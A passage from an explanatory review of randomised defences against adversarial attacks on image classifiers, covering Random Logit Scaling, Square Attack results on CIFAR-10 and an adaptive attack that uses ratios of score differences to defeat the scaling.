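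A version with fixed starting states scored 76.8%, almost the same as the randomised network. This suggests that the random starting states contribute little, although some other training settings also differed. Random starting states were not enough by themselves, since a randomised network with four-dimensional oscillators instead of two-dimensional ones scored only 0.03%.

The robustness also varies for reasons the paper does not explain. Two runs with identical listed settings scored 75.9% and 30.1%.

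### Misleading attackers who see only scores

Some noise defences target an attacker who cannot see the weights but receives a score for each label. Such an attacker makes small changes to the input and keeps those that reduce the correct label's lead over the others. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, disrupt this search by multiplying all the scores by a random positive number at each query. The highest score stays the highest, so the scaling doesn't change the predicted label.

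All members of this mixture therefore give the same label to any given picture. The mixture has the same adversarial risk as the network without scaling, and its matching-penny gap is zero. The defence can make adversarial examples harder to find, but it removes none of them. As Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge, it does not work against attackers who use only the predicted label, although those attackers usually need far more queries.

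Square Attack, a score-based attack, fooled an undefended ResNet-18 on all the CIFAR-10 pictures in the test, with a budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries. Scaling by a random number between 0.5 and 1,000 cut its success rate to 43.1%. Adding input noise at a level of 0.02 cut it only to 79.0% and lowered clean accuracy by 3.4 points. Dashtbani and colleagues added each defence to a network they had already trained, so the comparison with the undefended network isolates the effect of randomness at query time.

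The attacker could also repeat each query and average the scores. The next table gives the attack's success rate in per cent after at most 1,000 search steps.

| Defence | 1 query per step | 5 queries | 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling between 0.5 and 10 | 40.5 | 50.5 | 55.5 |
| Scaling between 0.5 and 1,000 | 36.3 | 41.2 | 42.5 |
| Input noise, level 0.01 | 56.8 | 77.4 | 82.7 |
| Input noise, level 0.02 | 57.0 | 67.2 | 74.2 |

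Averaging helps against both defences, but less against scaling over a wide range. An attacker can do better against scaling by using the ratios between score differences, which stay the same when all the scores are multiplied by the same number. Suppose the unscaled scores are 6, 4 and 1. The first score exceeds the second by 2 and the third by 5, so the ratio of these differences is 0.4 whatever m is. The ratio reaches zero exactly when the second score equals the first.

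Under the paper's threat model, the attacker receives the scaled scores and knows how the defence works. With three or more labels, the attacker can therefore use one query to compute a ratio that contains no randomness, and then search for changes that lower it. The success rates under averaging may greatly understate how well an attacker who knows about the scaling can do.
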